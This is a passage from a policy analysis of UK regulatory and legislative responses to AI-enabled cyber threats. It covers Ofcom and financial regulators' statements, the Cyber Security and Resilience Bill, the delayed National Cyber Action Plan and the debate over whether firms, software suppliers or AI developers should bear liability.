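Some firms already had legal security duties, so their regulators could ask for more than the ministers had. On 21 April, Ofcom wrote to the operators of essential services that it oversees and told them to assess the risks from frontier AI models and act on them in line with those duties. The ministers had not asked anyone to assess AI risks specifically. Ofcom also expected the operators to put in place measures in line with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which the ministers had only recommended. It said it would contact the operators to check their progress, whereas firms could expect no such follow-up to the open letter.

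The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement, which AI Tech Connect dates to 15 May. It covered governance, vulnerabilities, outside suppliers, protection and recovery, and gave much more practical detail than the ministers' letter. The three bodies said financial firms should be able to fix large numbers of flaws quickly, with automation where appropriate, and keep track of the open-source software in their systems. They also said firms should account for the growing danger of obsolete systems when deciding what to spend, and consider using AI in their defences.

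The three authorities added that they were not introducing new expectations. But their existing resilience rules are binding, so a bank that can't fix flaws fast enough may have to explain why to its supervisor. The Five Eyes agencies issued a similar joint warning in June, but it was not backed by binding rules.

The authorities also described the threat more strongly than Kendall and Jarvis had. They wrote that current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and doing so faster and more cheaply. AISI's tests support this only for some tasks on undefended systems.

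The chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about frontier AI models on 25 June, and the NCSC replied on 16 July. The committee published the two letters on 2 September as *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) and *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026).

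### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Bill that Kendall and Jarvis mentioned in their letter will create real obligations, though not for most of the people they were writing to. It updates regulations from 2018 that cover health, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) lists the main additions:

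- some medium and large managed service providers, the companies that run other organisations' IT
- data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner
- companies that remotely control household appliances using at least 300 megawatts of electricity
- individual suppliers that a regulator designates as critical, because an incident there could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life.

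The government told Parliament in a written statement that 12 regulators were responsible for these laws. Felix's *Building a resilient nation* gives the maximum fine as £17 million or 4% of global turnover.

Regulated organisations will have to send a first report within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller one within 72 hours, and the NCSC will receive both. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the requirement covers serious security breaches even if they have not yet interrupted a service. Data centres, managed service providers and digital services will also have to identify and inform customers whom an incident has probably harmed. This duty to inform customers may be the most useful part of the Bill for small firms, which might otherwise learn from the criminals that their IT provider has lost their data.

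The Bill does not cover retailers or carmakers as such, even though the attacks on Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover did much to draw ministers' attention to cyber security. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, defended this limit when a committee of MPs examined the Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)* records Narayan's argument that legal duties should protect services with little or no alternative, such as electricity, water and the NHS, and that the government should otherwise avoid "unnecessary burdens where other measures are available". Narayan cited the ministers' letter of October 2025 as one such measure for supermarkets and carmakers.

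Writing letters to ordinary firms was therefore a deliberate policy, and there is a case for it. If one supermarket is closed, shoppers can usually go to another, while hospital patients may have no choice. But a company can matter a great deal to the country without providing an essential service. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, according to Martin.

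Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* expects the Bill to affect firms outside its scope anyway, through the demands of their customers and insurers.

The Bill is in its last stages. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. But *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that enforcement will probably not begin until 2028. If AI capabilities double every four months, the rate the ministers quoted, they would double about five times between the letter and the start of 2028.

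### The National Cyber Action Plan

By 5 December the government still had not published the plan the ministers had promised "shortly" in April. Martin reports that the plan began as a national strategy due by the end of 2025. Keir Starmer's resignation as prime minister stopped a launch in July. Officials then missed a date in mid-November and now aim for 9 December. The similarly named *Government Cyber Action Plan* is a separate document about the security of public services.

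In November a House of Lords committee warned that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks. One of its members, Baroness Northover, called the plan's continued absence "serious". The government has continued to spend money and pursue the Bill, but the delay has left firms without a timetable for what it will do.

The part of the plan that the government has announced in advance goes well beyond the letter. It would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms to cyber criminals. Medium and large businesses would have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours of discovering them, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. Jen Ellis, a member of the Ransomware Task Force, doubts that the ban will stop attacks unless it covers far more organisations.

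The reporting duty could be valuable whatever happens to the ban, because so few victims now report attacks that nobody can say how much AI has increased their number. Unlike the letter, it would also place a legal obligation on ordinary companies. An earlier government had planned to consult on similar proposals in mid-2024, so the duty did not originate in the alarm over Mythos. Ministers still need Parliament to pass a National Security Bill, which Martin expects next year.

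### The October proposals

In a speech on AI and national security at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan, 2026). Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government planned to build on two pilot schemes in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. The government would also look at how to identify serious AI incidents and near misses, and prepare for incidents involving AI systems that act by themselves.

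Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, objected that the proposals contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

Narayan's historical example supports Polo's case. He recalled that Britain's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the country got inspectors to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has over a hundred technical experts but no law to enforce, so developers choose whether to let it test their models. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute had called for a regulator that could compel developers to provide access for testing, set conditions for releasing a model and intervene when it found harm. The proposal is described in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

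A week after the speech, the government proposed an amendment to the Bill to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further regulations and a consultation would follow. The amendment partly answers Polo because it would give the government a new power. The later regulations would determine how much it requires of AI developers.

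Other proposals would go further. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. *Tech suppliers tied to 'hostile states' face UK block* (MLex, 2026) summarised an August list of proposed amendments, which included a requirement for regulated AI services to prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. It is hard to see how a developer could prove this about any capable model, because the ability to find flaws for defenders is also useful to attackers.

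### Who should bear the burden

The disagreement over Narayan's proposals is partly about who should protect people from AI-enabled attacks and pay for it. Kendall and Jarvis gave most of this responsibility to the firms that might be attacked. The main alternatives are software makers and AI developers.

At CYBERUK, Jarvis argued that no government could make each organisation's security decisions for it. The autumn attacks support this, because a firm has to change its own leaked passwords and switch off services it has forgotten about. But asking more than a million employers to solve the same problems separately is inefficient, and few of the small ones have anyone trained to do it. Firms also find it hard to tell whether the software they buy is secure. The government acknowledged this "information asymmetry between vendors and buyers" in its impact assessment for the Bill.

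A software supplier can fix a flaw once for all its customers. In November 2025 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee urged ministers to make the NCSC's voluntary code for software security legally binding, with penalties. The government has instead recruited "ambassadors" to promote the code, including 14 more organisations this November. Lord Birt proposed an amendment to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* that would cover software providers. In late October the Bill still placed no duties on software developers, but the government promised in the Budget to consult next year on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit".

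The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, argues that such liability would stifle innovation. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but a liability law would also be hard to write. Almost every large program has flaws, so the law has to distinguish careless suppliers from unlucky ones, and American proposals stalled for years over how to do that.

Strict liability avoids that problem, because a claimant need only show that a defect in the product caused damage. On 8 October the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under Britain's existing strict liability rules. The EU is due to apply similar rules from 9 December, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). These reforms may do little for the firms the ministers addressed, because only individuals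 can claim under the EU rules and the British proposal would extend a consumer protection law. A shop that loses a week's sales because of insecure software would probably still have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

The case for putting more of the burden on AI developers is that there are few of them, they learn first what their models can do, and they decide when to release them. Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily. When an MP complained in May that the government relied too much on voluntary commitments, a minister replied that existing regulations applied to AI "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. This approach makes sense for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, because the bank has a regulator, but it offers much less protection against a criminal who uses AI to break into the bank.

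However, obligations on developers would not have prevented most of what the NCSC saw in the autumn. The attackers used free software and cheap open models, and Britain has little power over a foreign developer that has already released a model for anyone to download. Narayan acknowledged in October that open distribution made it impossible for any country to be "an isolated island". Strict British rules could also lead American companies to offer their best models to British defenders later than to others.

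Such obligations would be most useful for the strongest closed models, in the months before open-weight ones catch up. AISI estimated in July that this lead was four to seven months. A regulator could use the time to make sure software suppliers had access to a new model and had fixed the worst flaws it found, though their customers would still have to install the updates.
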